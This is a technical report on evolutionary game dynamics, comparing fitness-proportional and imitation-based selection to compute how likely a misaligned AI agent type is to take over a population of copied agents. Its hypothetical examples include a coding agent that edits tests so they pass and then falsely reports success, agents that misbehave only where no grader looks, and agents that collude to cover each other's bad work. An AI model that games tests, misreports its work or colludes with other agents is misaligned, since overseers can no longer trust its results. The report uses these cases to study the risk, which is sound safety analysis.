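# Whether a misaligned AI agent's odds of taking over a population depend on fitness-proportional or imitation-based selection

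## What it means for a misaligned agent type to invade a population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when successful individuals leave more copies of themselves or when others copy them. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in biology in the 1970s, and economists later adopted it. For finite populations, it can be used to calculate the odds that a single newcomer's descendants eventually make up the whole population. These odds matter when an organisation runs many AI agents and makes new ones from old ones, because a newcomer may behave in a way nobody wanted. The odds depend on how well the newcomer scores and on the size of the population, and can also depend on the update rule, which is the procedure for choosing which agent to copy and which to replace.

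Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a coding agent. Each copy has its own fine-tuned weights and memory file, and an automatic grader scores its work by counting passing tests. From time to time, the company replaces one copy with a duplicate of another that has scored well. Then a round of fine-tuning changes a single agent so that, when a task is too hard, it edits the tests until they pass and reports success. Nobody notices, and the agent is among the candidates the next time the company chooses one to copy.

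### Agents, types, copies and mutations

An agent here is the unit the company copies and replaces, either a set of weights or the same weights with a particular prompt and memory. A type is a heritable behavior, meaning one that passes from an agent to its copies. The test-editing habit is a type if it is stored in the weights or in a memory file that the copy receives. If it arose from one long conversation that the copy never receives, it disappears with that conversation and selection cannot spread it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a strict version of this definition, in which a trait is heritable only if every possible descendant of a program with the trait also has it.

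A mutation is any change that gives an agent a heritable disposition its source lacked. A fine-tuning run, an edited prompt or a bad note in memory can cause one. Harris points out that biological mutations are small and random, whereas AI systems that design their own successors can make large, directed changes. However the mutation arose, the models below start with one agent of the new type, the mutant, in a population where all the others are of the existing type, the residents. They also assume that no further mutation occurs until one of the two types has died out.

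A misaligned type is one whose behaviour its developers or users would reject if they saw all of it, regardless of its score. Defining misalignment independently of the score matters because selection acts on the score.

### Selection acts on the score

An agent's payoff is its score. A misaligned type can have a higher, equal or lower payoff than an aligned one, so we can't infer its odds of taking over from its misalignment alone. The test-editing agent scores higher than its honest peers as long as the grader counts passing tests. An agent that misbehaves only on ungraded tasks scores the same as they do. An agent that spends effort hiding something, or that a monitor sometimes catches, may score lower.

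Harris models the first case mathematically. In his model, humans control the fitness function, which allocates computing resources to each program's descendants, but that function need not match what is useful to people. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive fitness on top of its real capability, evolution selects for both capability and deception. He suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria to reduce the risk, though, as the test-editing agent shows, an automatic criterion is only as objective as its protection from tampering. His model tracks expected population shares, so it omits the role of chance in whether a single agent's descendants spread or die out, which finite-population models include.

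An agent's payoff may also depend on how many agents of each type there are, which is called frequency dependence. For example, agents that vouch for each other's work score better when there are more of them. The simplest models also assume a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to meet, or be compared with, any other.

### Two update rules in a population of five

Suppose the company runs only five agents, four aligned residents and one misaligned mutant. The first update rule is fitness-proportional selection, usually called the Moran process. Each agent has a fitness, a positive number computed from its payoff that sets its chance of being copied. The function that converts payoff to fitness, usually linear or exponential, is the payoff-to-fitness mapping. Let each resident have fitness 1 and the mutant fitness 2. One step then runs as follows.

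1. The system draws one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, compare this to a roulette wheel whose fields are as large as the fitnesses. The mutant's field covers a third of the wheel and each resident's field a sixth.
2. The system removes one of the five agents at random, without regard to score. It may remove the very agent it has just drawn for copying.
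3. The new copy fills the empty place.

The number of mutants rises to two if the wheel picks the mutant and a resident is removed, which happens in about 27 percent of steps. It falls to zero if the wheel picks a resident and the mutant is removed, which happens in about 13 percent. In the remaining 60 percent, an agent replaces another of its own type, or itself, and the number stays the same.

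The second rule is pairwise comparison. No agent has to be shut down here; one agent changes its behaviour after a look at another.

1. The system picks one agent at random, the focal agent.
2. It picks one of the other four at random as the role model.
3. It compares the two payoffs. The focal agent then adopts the role model's type with a probability that rises with the role model's lead, and otherwise stays as it is.

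The usual choice for that probability is the Fermi function, an S-shaped curve from statistical physics. It equals one half when the two payoffs are equal and approaches one when the role model's payoff is much higher. A focal agent can also copy the type of a role model with a lower payoff, but this is less likely. The curve's steepness depends on the selection intensity, which measures how strongly payoffs affect copying under either rule. At zero intensity, payoffs have no effect and copying is random.

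Suppose the mutant's advantage means that a resident adopts the mutant's type with probability two thirds, and the mutant adopts a resident's type with probability one third. In three steps out of five, the draw pairs two residents, so the mutant count cannot change. Overall, the count rises in about 13 percent of steps and falls in about 7 percent.

So a gain is twice as likely as a loss under both rules, although pairwise comparison is slower. The ratios match because of the numbers chosen. Pairwise comparison depends on the gap between two payoffs, while fitness-proportional selection depends on each agent's share of the total fitness, so a change in scoring can alter one without changing the other. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, observe that researchers typically pick one kind of rule without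 justifying the choice, and often treat the two as interchangeable.

The two rules have separate origins. In an older model by Sewall Wright, each generation replaces the previous one all at once. Patrick Moran's *Random processes in genetics* (1958) modified that model so that births and deaths happen one at a time. Fitness in that tradition did not depend on a game. In 2004, *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues) and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues) extended the process to games, where fitness depends on how many agents of each type are present. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006), Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco defined pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, which a few earlier authors had used for similar purposes. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco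 wanted one framework that covered every selection intensity, from pure chance to the better scorer always winning. In their version, one member of the pair always replaces the other. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) lets only the focal agent switch, as in this report, which halves the speed. The odds of a takeover stay the same because gains and losses slow down equally.

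### The several meanings of "imitation"

The word "imitation" refers to quite different procedures in these papers. Traulsen and colleagues reserve "imitation dynamics" for the extreme case in which the fitter of two individuals always replaces the other. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, use the term for any process in which absent types stay absent and mixed populations do not last. That definition is broad enough to include fitness-proportional selection. The class of imitation dynamics that Fudenberg and Imhof (2007) analyse in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* also includes the Moran process with frequency-dependent fitness.

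In *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) list three classical imitation rules for populations on networks. Under the "death-birth" rule, an individual gives up its own strategy and copies a neighbour chosen in proportion to fitness. Under the "imitation" rule, its own strategy competes with those of all its neighbours. Under pairwise comparison, a single neighbour serves as the role model. The choice of rule matters because on some networks the death-birth rule favours cooperation when its benefits are large enough relative to its costs, while pairwise comparison never does.

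Here "imitation" means only pairwise comparison, in which an agent compares its payoff with that of one randomly chosen agent and may switch to the other's type. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) calls this step "Fermi imitation dynamics". It is unrelated to imitation learning, the machine-learning term for training a model on demonstrations.

### Chance loss and the neutral benchmark

A single agent with an advantage can still die out by chance, although theorists often treat selection in a very large population as a smooth flow in which a type with an advantage grows and one without it shrinks. In the five-agent example, the mutant had twice the fitness of its peers, but the first change in its numbers was still a loss one time in three. If its advantage stays at two to one, it takes over the population with a probability of about 52 percent. In a population of a thousand, the probability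 is 50 percent, because nearly all the risk of extinction comes in the first few steps, while the type has only a handful of members. With a one percent advantage in a population of a thousand, the type takes over only about one time in a hundred.

A mutant's fixation probability is the probability that its descendants come to fill the whole population. For a neutral mutant, which has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, this is 1/N in a population of N agents. If the process runs long enough without new mutations, all the agents will descend from just one of today's agents, and when payoffs make no difference, each of today's agents is equally likely to be that ancestor. In a population of 1,000, the one percent advantage therefore multiplies the mutant's chances by ten, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

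The benchmark of 1/N is the same under both update rules. Traulsen and Hauert show that it holds for any process in which the mutant count is equally likely to rise or fall by one, and both rules meet that condition when payoffs are equal. In the company's population of a hundred, the agent that misbehaves only where nobody grades therefore has a one percent chance of taking over. That chance applies each time such a mutant appears. If a hundred appear, each taking over or dying out before the next, the probability of at least one takeover is about 63 percent.

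A mutant less fit than the residents can still take over by chance, but this is much less likely in a large population. A mutant that is 10 percent less fit has a 16 percent chance of taking over a population of five, compared with the benchmark of 20 percent. In a population of a hundred, its chance is about three in a million.

### Invasion, takeover and long-run prevalence

In the technical literature, "invasion" means only that a lone mutant tends to increase at first. Whether its type takes over (fixation) and how common the type is in the long run, when mutations keep occurring, are separate questions. With constant fitness, the answers for invasion and fixation agree, because a mutant that is fitter at the start stays fitter as it spreads. They can differ when fitness depends on how common each type is (frequency dependence).

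A newcomer that starts with half the fitness of its peers can still take over a population almost as often as one that is equally fit. The textbook chapter *Moran Process* gives the example of a reading group of four students, one of whom starts to cite a preprint instead of the usual textbook. Alone, this student has half the fitness of each of the others. When two students cite each source, those citing the preprint are fitter by a ratio of four to three, and when three cite the preprint, the last student citing the textbook has a fitness of zero. The preprint takes over with a probability of two in nine, slightly below the one in four it would have if all the students were always equally fit.

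In other games, selection favours either invasion or replacement and opposes the other. Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours invasion if a lone mutant is fitter than the residents, and replacement if the mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, where N is the population size. The results below are for two of their games under the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff and a population of twenty. The last row assumes that mutations are rare and equally frequent in both directions.

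| | Mutant type ahead when rare | Mutant type ahead when common |
|---|---|---|
| Lone mutant's fitness compared with a resident's | 4.5% higher | 10.5% lower |
| Probability of takeover (neutral: 5%) | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Share of time the mutant's type fills the population | 38% | 84% |

In the game on the left, an agent earns slightly more than its rivals when most of its partners are of the other type. A lone mutant therefore earns more than the residents, but once six of the twenty agents are mutants, the residents earn more, and the last of them are hard to displace. In the game on the right, two mutants who meet earn 2.9 each, while two residents earn 2. A lone mutant has no partner of its own type, so it earns less than the residents. If the number of mutants reaches six by chance, they earn more than the residents, and their advantage then grows. Agents that cover for each other's bad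 work would fit this pattern.

The right-hand game is more worrying for safety evaluators. If they put one misaligned agent among aligned ones and found that it scored worse, they would be right to conclude that selection opposes invasion, but the result would be misleading about takeover. This is why Nowak and colleagues call a resident type evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both the mutant's invasion and its replacement of the resident.

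How common each type is in the long run depends on the odds of takeover in both directions. When mutations are rare, the population consists of a single type almost all of the time and occasionally switches to the other, as Fudenberg and Imhof established in their 2006 note. In the left-hand game, a lone aligned agent has a 7.5 percent chance of taking over a misaligned population, while a lone misaligned agent has a 4.6 percent chance of taking over an aligned one. The population is therefore aligned most of the time, but it is still misaligned more than a third of the time, even though selection opposes the misaligned type's takeover.

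These shares also depend on how often each kind of mutation occurs, which no score measures. If aligned agents turned misaligned ten times as often as misaligned agents turned aligned, the misaligned type's share of the time in the left-hand game would rise from 38 to 86 percent, even with the same payoffs.

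## Computing the takeover odds under each rule

The same formula gives a lone mutant's odds of taking over under either update rule, as long as the number of misaligned agents changes by at most one per update. The calculation has four steps. A is the misaligned type and B is the aligned type.

1. For each possible number i of misaligned agents, from 1 to N − 1, work out the payoff of a misaligned agent, π_A(i), and of an aligned agent, π_B(i).
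2. From those payoffs and the update rule, write down T⁺(i), the probability that the next step raises the count from i to i + 1, and T⁻(i), the probability that it lowers the count to i − 1.
3. Divide the chance of a loss by the chance of a gain: γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i).
4. Put the ratios into the formula for the fixation probability ρ, where k runs from 1 to N − 1:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ≤ₖ T⁻(i)/T⁺(i))

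Written out in full, the denominator is 1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1).

In the five-agent company, a loss was half as likely as a gain at every count, so each γ is 1/2. The denominator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 31/16, and the odds are 16/31, or 52 percent. In the reading group of four students, γ was 2 when one student cited the preprint, 3/4 when two did, and 0 when three did. The denominator is 1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5, so the odds are two in nine.

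The payoffs in step 1 must cover every mixture of the two types. An evaluation that places one misaligned agent among 99 aligned ones gives only γ(1), leaving the other 98 ratios unknown. If the payoffs depend on the mixture, the evaluator must also measure them at other counts or model how they change. The low counts need the most care because γ(1) appears in every product in the sum, but γ(N−1) appears only in the last.

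### Deriving the formula

Traulsen and Hauert derive the formula by asking what can happen in a single step. Let φ(i) be the probability that the misaligned type eventually fills the population when it now has i members. With no members it can never return, so φ(0) = 0. With N members it has already taken over, so φ(N) = 1. Between these ends, the next step lowers the count, leaves it alone or raises it, and the process then continues from wherever it has landed:

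φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i−1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i+1)

Subtracting φ(i) from both sides and collecting terms gives

T⁺(i) [φ(i+1) − φ(i)] = T⁻(i) [φ(i) − φ(i−1)]

The probability of staying put has dropped out, so a rule's speed has no effect on the odds.

Each square bracket is now an increment, the amount that one more misaligned agent adds to the odds. Dividing by T⁺(i) shows that each increment equals the one before it multiplied by γ(i). The first increment is φ(1) − φ(0), which is just ρ, the quantity wanted. The next is ργ(1), the one after that is ργ(1)γ(2), and so on. All N increments together must climb from φ(0) = 0 to φ(N) = 1, so they add up to one:

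ρ [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N−1)] = 1

Dividing by the bracket gives the formula for ρ. If gains and losses are equally likely at every count, all N terms in the bracket equal one and ρ is 1/N, the neutral benchmark. If γ is the same at every count but differs from one, the bracket is a geometric series and the formula simplifies to ρ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᴺ).

If a fine-tuning run changes j agents at once, their type's odds of taking over are the sum of the first j increments. The last increment is the probability that a lone aligned agent would win back an otherwise misaligned population. It equals ρ multiplied by all the ratios from γ(1) to γ(N−1).

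A program can do the whole calculation in one short loop. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, point out that a literal translation of the formula recomputes each product from scratch, which takes N(N−1)/2 evaluations of the ratio. Keeping a running product cuts this to N − 1, or from 499,500 to 999 for a thousand agents.

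### The ratio under each rule

With f_A and f_B for the two fitnesses at count i, the probabilities under fitness-proportional selection (the copying draw times the random removal) are

T⁺(i) = [i f_A / (i f_A + (N−i) f_B)] × (N−i)/N

T⁻(i) = [(N−i) f_B / (i f_A + (N−i) f_B)] × i/N

Both expressions contain i, N − i, N and the population's total fitness. These cancel in the division, leaving γ(i) = f_B/f_A. This equals f(βπ_B)/f(βπ_A), where f maps payoff to fitness and β is the selection intensity.

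Under pairwise comparison, the count can change only if the focal agent and the role model are of different types. The chance of drawing an aligned focal agent and a misaligned role model is the same as the chance of the opposite draw, i(N−i)/(N(N−1)), so it cancels too. The Fermi function supplies the rest. An aligned agent adopts the misaligned type with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_A−π_B))), and a misaligned agent adopts the aligned type with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(π_A−π_B))). Dividing the chance of a loss by the chance of a gain leaves

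γ(i) = exp(−β(π_A − π_B))

The takeover odds depend on the ratio of two fitnesses under fitness-proportional selection, and on the difference between two payoffs under pairwise comparison. Adding the same amount to both numbers changes their ratio but not their difference, while multiplying both by the same factor changes their difference but not their ratio. Wu and colleagues show this contrast on a contour map with one type's payoff on each axis. For the Fermi function, the contour lines are parallel to the diagonal because only the gap between the payoffs matters. For a linear payoff-to-fitness mapping, the lines are not parallel, and the same gap has less effect at high payoffs than at low ones.

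The takeover odds depend as much on how payoff maps to fitness as on the selection rule. With an exponential mapping, f_B/f_A equals exp(−β(π_A−π_B)), so fitness-proportional selection gives the same odds as pairwise comparison.

### A hundred agents and a one-point lead

Among the company's hundred coding agents, an agent's score is the number of tests it passes. Each aligned agent scores 10, and the one misaligned agent scores 11 because it edits a test it cannot pass. These scores stay the same however many agents of each type there are.

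If the company copies agents in proportion to their raw scores, fitness equals payoff, so γ = 10/11 and ρ = (1 − 10/11)/(1 − (10/11)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.091. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, γ = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and ρ ≈ 0.632. The same one-test lead appears to give the misaligned type a 9 percent chance of taking over under the first rule and a 63 percent chance under the second.

If the company adds ninety easy tests that every agent passes, the scores become 101 and 100, and the fitness ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.01. The odds under fitness-proportional selection drop to about 0.016, not far above the neutral 0.01. Under pairwise comparison they stay at 0.632, because the lead is still one test.

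If the company instead returns to the original tests and awards ten points for each, the scores are 110 and 100. The ratio is 1.1 again, so fitness-proportional selection still gives the misaligned type a 0.091 probability of taking over. But the difference is now ten points, so under imitation-based selection, with β still at 1, the misaligned type is almost certain to take over.

| Scores (misaligned, aligned) | Fitness-proportional, fitness = score | Pairwise comparison, β = 1 | Pairwise comparison, β = ln 1.1 |
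|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10 | 0.091 | 0.632 | 0.091 |
| 101, 100 | 0.016 | 0.632 | 0.091 |
| 110, 100 | 0.091 | 0.99995 | 0.614 |

The last column uses a smaller selection intensity, β = ln 1.1, or about 0.095. With the original scores, exp(−β(π_A−π_B)) equals 1/1.1, the same ratio as under fitness-proportional selection. Every term in the formula is therefore the same, so the two rules give the same odds. The odds also match from other starting points. If fine-tuning had produced five misaligned agents at once, their type would have a 38 percent chance of taking over under either rule.

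The gap between 9 and 63 percent therefore comes from how β was set. When payoffs are constant, each rule reduces to a single ratio, and the two ratios are equal if β is set by dividing the logarithm of the fitness ratio by the payoff difference. Setting β to 1 made selection about ten times stronger than that, so the two figures are not evidence that imitation is riskier.

β determines how often an agent switches to a role model that scores higher. An agent one test behind its role model switches 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 52 percent of the time at β = ln 1.1. An organisation with logs of such comparisons can estimate β. If agents switch with probability p to a role model that leads by d points, β is ln(p/(1−p)) divided by d.

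A β matched to one pair of scores does not carry over to another pair, as the second and third rows of the table show. To restore the match, β would have to fall to ln 1.01 after the ninety easy tests, and to a tenth of ln 1.1 after the switch to ten points per test. If payoffs change with the mixture of types, the pair of payoffs may differ at every count within a single takeover, and one β will generally not match them all.

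### A closed formula for two-player games

The payoffs often come from encounters between pairs of agents. Let a misaligned agent earn a when it meets another misaligned agent and b when it meets an aligned one. Let an aligned agent earn c from a misaligned partner and d from an aligned one. If every agent meets every other equally often, the average payoffs are

π_A(i) = [a(i−1) + b(N−i)]/(N−1)

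π_B(i) = [ci + d(N−i−1)]/(N−1)

The difference between them is a straight line in i. It equals ui + v, where the slope u is [(a−c) + (d−b)]/(N−1) and the constant v is [N(b−d) − (a−d)]/(N−1). This makes the Fermi rule unusually convenient, because multiplying exponentials only requires adding their exponents. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, use this to replace the products with a single exact sum over k from 1 to N − 1:

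ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp{−β[k²u/2 + k(u/2 + v)]})

Traulsen and colleagues had earlier gone one step further and replaced the sum with an integral. The result uses the error function erf, which is available in any statistics package and is closely related to the area under a bell curve. In terms of average payoffs it reads

ρ ≈ [erf(ξ(1)) − erf(ξ(0))] / [erf(ξ(N)) − erf(ξ(0))], with ξ(k) = √(β/(2u)) × (ku + v)

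Replacing ξ(1) with ξ(j) gives the odds for j initial mutants. If u is negative, the square root is imaginary, but the imaginary parts cancel and the answer is still an ordinary probability. If u is zero, the payoff lead is the same at every count and the formula becomes

ρ = (1 − exp(−βv)) / (1 − exp(−βvN))

which is exact and covers the example of the hundred coding agents.

In one of the games from Taylor and colleagues tabulated earlier, with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, the misaligned type starts behind but pulls ahead once it has six members out of twenty. At β = 1, the exact sum and the error-function formula both give a lone misaligned agent a 5.5 percent chance of taking over. This is close to the 5.6 percent found under fitness-proportional selection with fitness equal to payoff, and slightly above the neutral 5 percent. The two rules differ much more on the reverse takeover,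 where a lone aligned agent wins back the population with a probability of 1.0 percent under fitness-proportional selection but only about 0.09 percent under pairwise comparison at this β.

At β = 10, the misaligned type's odds fall to 0.08 percent, because strong selection makes it very hard for the type to grow from one member to six while it scores worse than its rivals. So in this game, β alone determines whether the odds are above or below the neutral benchmark. The error-function formula is less accurate at this intensity, giving 0.10 percent. Traulsen and colleagues found excellent agreement between the formula and simulations of twenty agents, but at lower intensities. A computer can calculate the exact sum almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation when selection is strong.

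### Common mistakes

**Negative fitness.** Linear mappings such as f = 1 + βπ can produce negative fitness values when the grader subtracts points for errors, and fitness-proportional selection cannot use negative weights. The formula may still return a plausible answer. Suppose the misaligned agent scores −3, the aligned agents score −4, and β is 0.5. The fitnesses are then −0.5 and −1, so f_B/f_A is 2, which makes the misaligned agent half as fit as its peers even though it scored higher. *The Cooperation Ceiling* uses a selection intensity low enough to keep every fitness positive. Hindersin and colleagues use the exponential mapping, which is positive for any payoff and needs no such limit.

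Under proportional selection, a one-point lead can give anything from nearly neutral odds to a certain takeover, depending on an arbitrary baseline. Designers of genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by copying and varying the better candidates, met this problem long ago. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) gives the example of two candidates with fitness 1 and 2. Proportional selection picks the better one two times in three, but only 52 percent of the time if 10 is added to both values. One remedy the paper describes is to subtract the worst recent fitness from every score. Subtracting the full 10 from the coding agents' scores of 11 and 10 would leave 1 and 0, and the misaligned type would be certain to take over.

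Whether that is an error depends on the system. If the company's software draws agents in proportion to raw scores, ninety easy tests do weaken selection. If the assessor merely assumed that fitness equals the reported score, the result depends on how scores happen to be reported. Arena, which ranks AI models using people's votes, multiplies its estimated coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, calling this "a purely cosmetic transformation". It is cosmetic for Arena's own predictions, but it changes the takeover odds under both rules. Coefficients of 0.25 and 0 become scores of 1100 and 1000. In a population of a hundred, adding 1000 lowers the higher scorer's odds under fitness-proportional selection from certainty to 9 percent. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, multiplying by 400 raises those odds from 22 percent to almost 100 percent.

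The average payoffs above contain i − 1 and N − i − 1 because no agent meets itself. Taylor and colleagues give a game in which ignoring this changes the result. Every agent, whatever its own type, earns 3 from a partner of the helpful type and 1 from a partner of the other type. Suppose the aligned agents are the helpful type. If self-encounters are included, both types earn the same and a misaligned mutant looks neutral. Without them, an aligned agent has one fewer helpful partner than a misaligned agent, so the misaligned type earns 2/(N − 1) more on average, however many misaligned agents there are. In a population of 100 under pairwise comparison with β = 1, the mutant's odds of taking over are 2.3 percent instead of 1 percent. In larger populations the payoff lead is smaller, but it acts over more steps on the way to takeover, so the odds remain about 2.3 times the neutral benchmark.

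**Two values of β can be compared only if they are in the same units.** The exponent in the Fermi function must be a pure number, so β is measured per point of score. On a suite of 200 tests, for example, a β of 1 per percentage point equals a β of 0.5 per test. In *Boltzmann Weighted Selection Improves Performance of Genetic Algorithms*, de la Maza and Tidor (1991) make the same observation about exponential selection, whose strength they set with a "temperature" equal to 1/β. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect selection, but multiplying every score by a constant does, unless the temperature is multiplied by the same constant.

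Papers also define payoff differently. Traulsen and colleagues add up an agent's earnings over all its partners, while later work usually averages them. Their β of 0.1 in a population of twenty is equivalent to a β of 1.9 with average payoffs, because each agent has nineteen partners.

β can mean different things under the two rules. For scores of 11 and 10, β = 1 gives odds of 0.632 under pairwise comparison, but 0.083 under fitness-proportional selection with f = 1 + βπ. Raising β in the linear mapping cannot close the gap, because the fitness ratio (1 + 11β)/(1 + 10β) never exceeds 1.1 and so the odds never exceed 0.091. A fair comparison reports the unitless ratio γ that each rule produces at each count.

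## When the two rules agree and when they differ

Fitness-proportional selection and pairwise comparison favor the same type at every count, as long as a higher payoff makes an agent more likely to be copied. If misaligned agents outscore aligned ones when there are i of them, their number is more likely to rise than to fall under either rule, but how much more likely depends on the rule. If the misaligned type is ahead at every count, its takeover odds are above the neutral 1/N under both rules, and if it is behind at every count, they are below 1/N under both. If it is ahead at some counts and behind at others, the result also depends on how strongly each rule favors the higher-scoring type at each count, so the odds can be above 1/N under one rule and below it under the other.

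### A lead that never changes sign

Let L(i) = π_A(i) − π_B(i) be the misaligned type's lead when it has i members. Under fitness-proportional selection, the ratio of losses to gains is γ(i) = f(βπ_B)/f(βπ_A), which is below 1 exactly when L(i) is positive, provided f is positive and increasing. Under pairwise comparison, the focal agent adopts the role model's type with probability g(β × the role model's lead), where g is an imitation function such as the Fermi function. The ratio is then γ(i) = g(−βL(i))/g(βL(i)), which is also below 1 exactly when L(i) is positive, provided g is increasing.

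If the misaligned type is ahead at every count, every product in the sum 1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … is below 1, so the N terms add up to less than N and ρ exceeds 1/N. If the type is behind at every count, every product is above 1 and ρ is less than 1/N. Both results hold for any increasing f and g.

If a fine-tuning run changes j agents at once and every γ is below 1, the first j increments in the odds are the largest, so their sum also exceeds the neutral share of j/N. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) proves this for fitness-proportional selection with linear fitness, and the same reasoning works for pairwise comparison.

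An evaluator can therefore sometimes tell whether the misaligned type's odds of taking over exceed 1/N without knowing the update rule or β. If payoffs come from encounters between pairs of agents, the lead is linear in i, so it has the same sign everywhere if it has the same sign at both ends. The evaluator then needs only two tests, one with a single misaligned agent among aligned ones and one with a single aligned agent among misaligned ones. If the misaligned type scores higher in both, its odds exceed 1/N under either rule. When agents work in larger groups, the lead may be nonlinear and change sign between the ends, so the evaluator also needs tests at intermediate counts.

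This doesn't determine how far the odds are above 1/N. The coding agent with the one-test lead had odds above 1/N under both rules, but by very different margins.

### Three agents and a colluding type

The smallest population in which a lead can change sign has three agents. Suppose a colluding agent earns 9 when it works with another colluder and 1 when it works with an aligned agent, while an aligned agent always earns 2. A lone colluder has only aligned partners, so it earns 1, one point less than the aligned agents. If there are two colluders, each has one partner of each type and earns 5 on average, three points more than the remaining aligned agent.

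Under fitness-proportional selection with fitness 1 + βπ, the two ratios are γ(1) = (1 + 2β)/(1 + β) and γ(2) = (1 + 2β)/(1 + 5β). Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, they are γ(1) = exp(β) and γ(2) = exp(−3β). The odds of takeover are ρ = 1/(1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2)) under both rules, and both give the neutral benchmark of 0.333 when β = 0.

| β | Fitness-proportional, fitness 1 + βπ | Pairwise comparison, Fermi function |
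|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.337 | 0.342 |
| 0.4 | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.271 | 0.00005 |
| Limit as β grows | 0.263 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the colluder's odds are slightly above the benchmark under both rules, and at β = 1 they are below it under both. The odds fall below the benchmark at β = 0.25 under fitness-proportional selection and at about β = 0.48 under pairwise comparison, so the rules give opposite results between those values. At β = 0.4, for example, selection opposes the colluder's takeover under the first rule and favours it under the second.

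The two rules still disagree when each has its own β. At β = 1, fitness-proportional selection gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5. Pairwise comparison needs a β of about 0.41 to reproduce the first ratio and about 0.23 to reproduce the second. Some intermediate value would match the odds for a lone colluder in this game, but not the odds for other games or other starting numbers.

The large gap at β = 10 comes from the first step. Under pairwise comparison, being one point behind makes a lone colluder about 22,000 times as likely to disappear as to gain a partner. Under fitness-proportional selection, a lone colluder with fitness 11 competes with aligned agents of fitness 21, so it is only about twice as likely to disappear as to gain a partner.

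### Why the rules agree under weak selection

The two rules nearly agree in the table's first row, as they generally do when selection is weak. This is the main argument for treating them as interchangeable. Selection is weak when payoffs have only a small effect on the whole course of a takeover. For payoff leads of about one point, this requires β to be small compared with 1/N.

When β is small, both rules have γ(i) ≈ 1 − βL(i), and a product of the first k ratios is approximately 1 − β[L(1) + … + L(k)]. The lead L(1) enters all N − 1 products, L(2) enters N − 2 of them, and L(i) enters N − i. Adding up the products and inverting the sum gives

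ρ ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) Σᵢ (N − i) L(i)

where i runs from 1 to N − 1. For the three agents, the weighted sum of the leads is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1, so ρ is approximately 1/3 + β/9 under either rule. The colluder's later gain slightly outweighs its early loss, even though the early loss counts double.

In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues show that the same expression holds for other fitness mappings and imitation functions once β is rescaled. For a fitness mapping, the scaling factor is f′(0)/f(0), the relative rate at which fitness rises with payoff when selection is close to zero. For an imitation function, it is 2g′(0)/g(0). The factor is 1 for both the linear mapping and the Fermi function used above, so their columns in the table start out close together.

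In games between pairs of agents, the lead is a straight line in i, so its weighted average in the formula equals its value at the weighted average of the counts. With weights N − i, that average count is (N + 1)/3. Under weak selection, a lone misaligned agent's odds of taking over therefore exceed 1/N exactly when its type would be ahead with (N + 1)/3 members.

In a large population this is the one-third rule, which Nowak and colleagues first found for the Moran process. It applies to games in which each type does better when it is common. Let x* be the misaligned type's share of the population at which both types earn the same payoff. In terms of the four payoffs, x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). Selection favours the misaligned type's takeover if x* is below one third. In the collusion game x* is one eighth, so if selection is weak enough, a lone colluder in a large population is more likely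 to take over than a neutral mutant.

The rule also holds in Sewall Wright's model, where a whole generation is replaced at once rather than one agent at a time. Wu and colleagues credit Lessard and Ladret with extending it to a very broad family of processes from population genetics, in which the types do not differ too much in reproductive success.

### Exceptions to the one-third rule

The rule can fail even under weak selection if copying barely responds to small leads. Wu and colleagues replace the payoff difference in the Fermi function with its cube. The resulting function is flat around zero, so the terms in β and β² vanish and the first effect of selection appears at β³. In the formula, the cubes of the leads then replace the leads themselves, so large leads have far more influence than small ones. For a large population, their expansion gives a threshold for x* of about 0.377 instead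 of 0.333. A misaligned type that draws level at 35 percent of the population would have below-neutral odds with the ordinary Fermi function and above-neutral odds with the cubic one. With a cubic fitness mapping, x* alone is not always enough to determine whether the odds are above neutral, because the condition also depends on the payoffs themselves.

When agents copy only those with strictly higher scores, there is no weak-selection regime. A small lead has the same effect on the direction of change as a large one, so the odds of takeover are 0 or 1 as long as the two types never tie. A lone colluder in the three-agent game would have no chance under this rule, however small the payoffs were.

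Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics*, find that under weak selection, different mappings from payoff to fitness are equivalent up to a constant factor, as are different imitation functions. If the factor is negative, the one-third rule reverses. This happens when fitness falls as payoff rises, for example if a company feeds an error count into its copying system as though it were a score.

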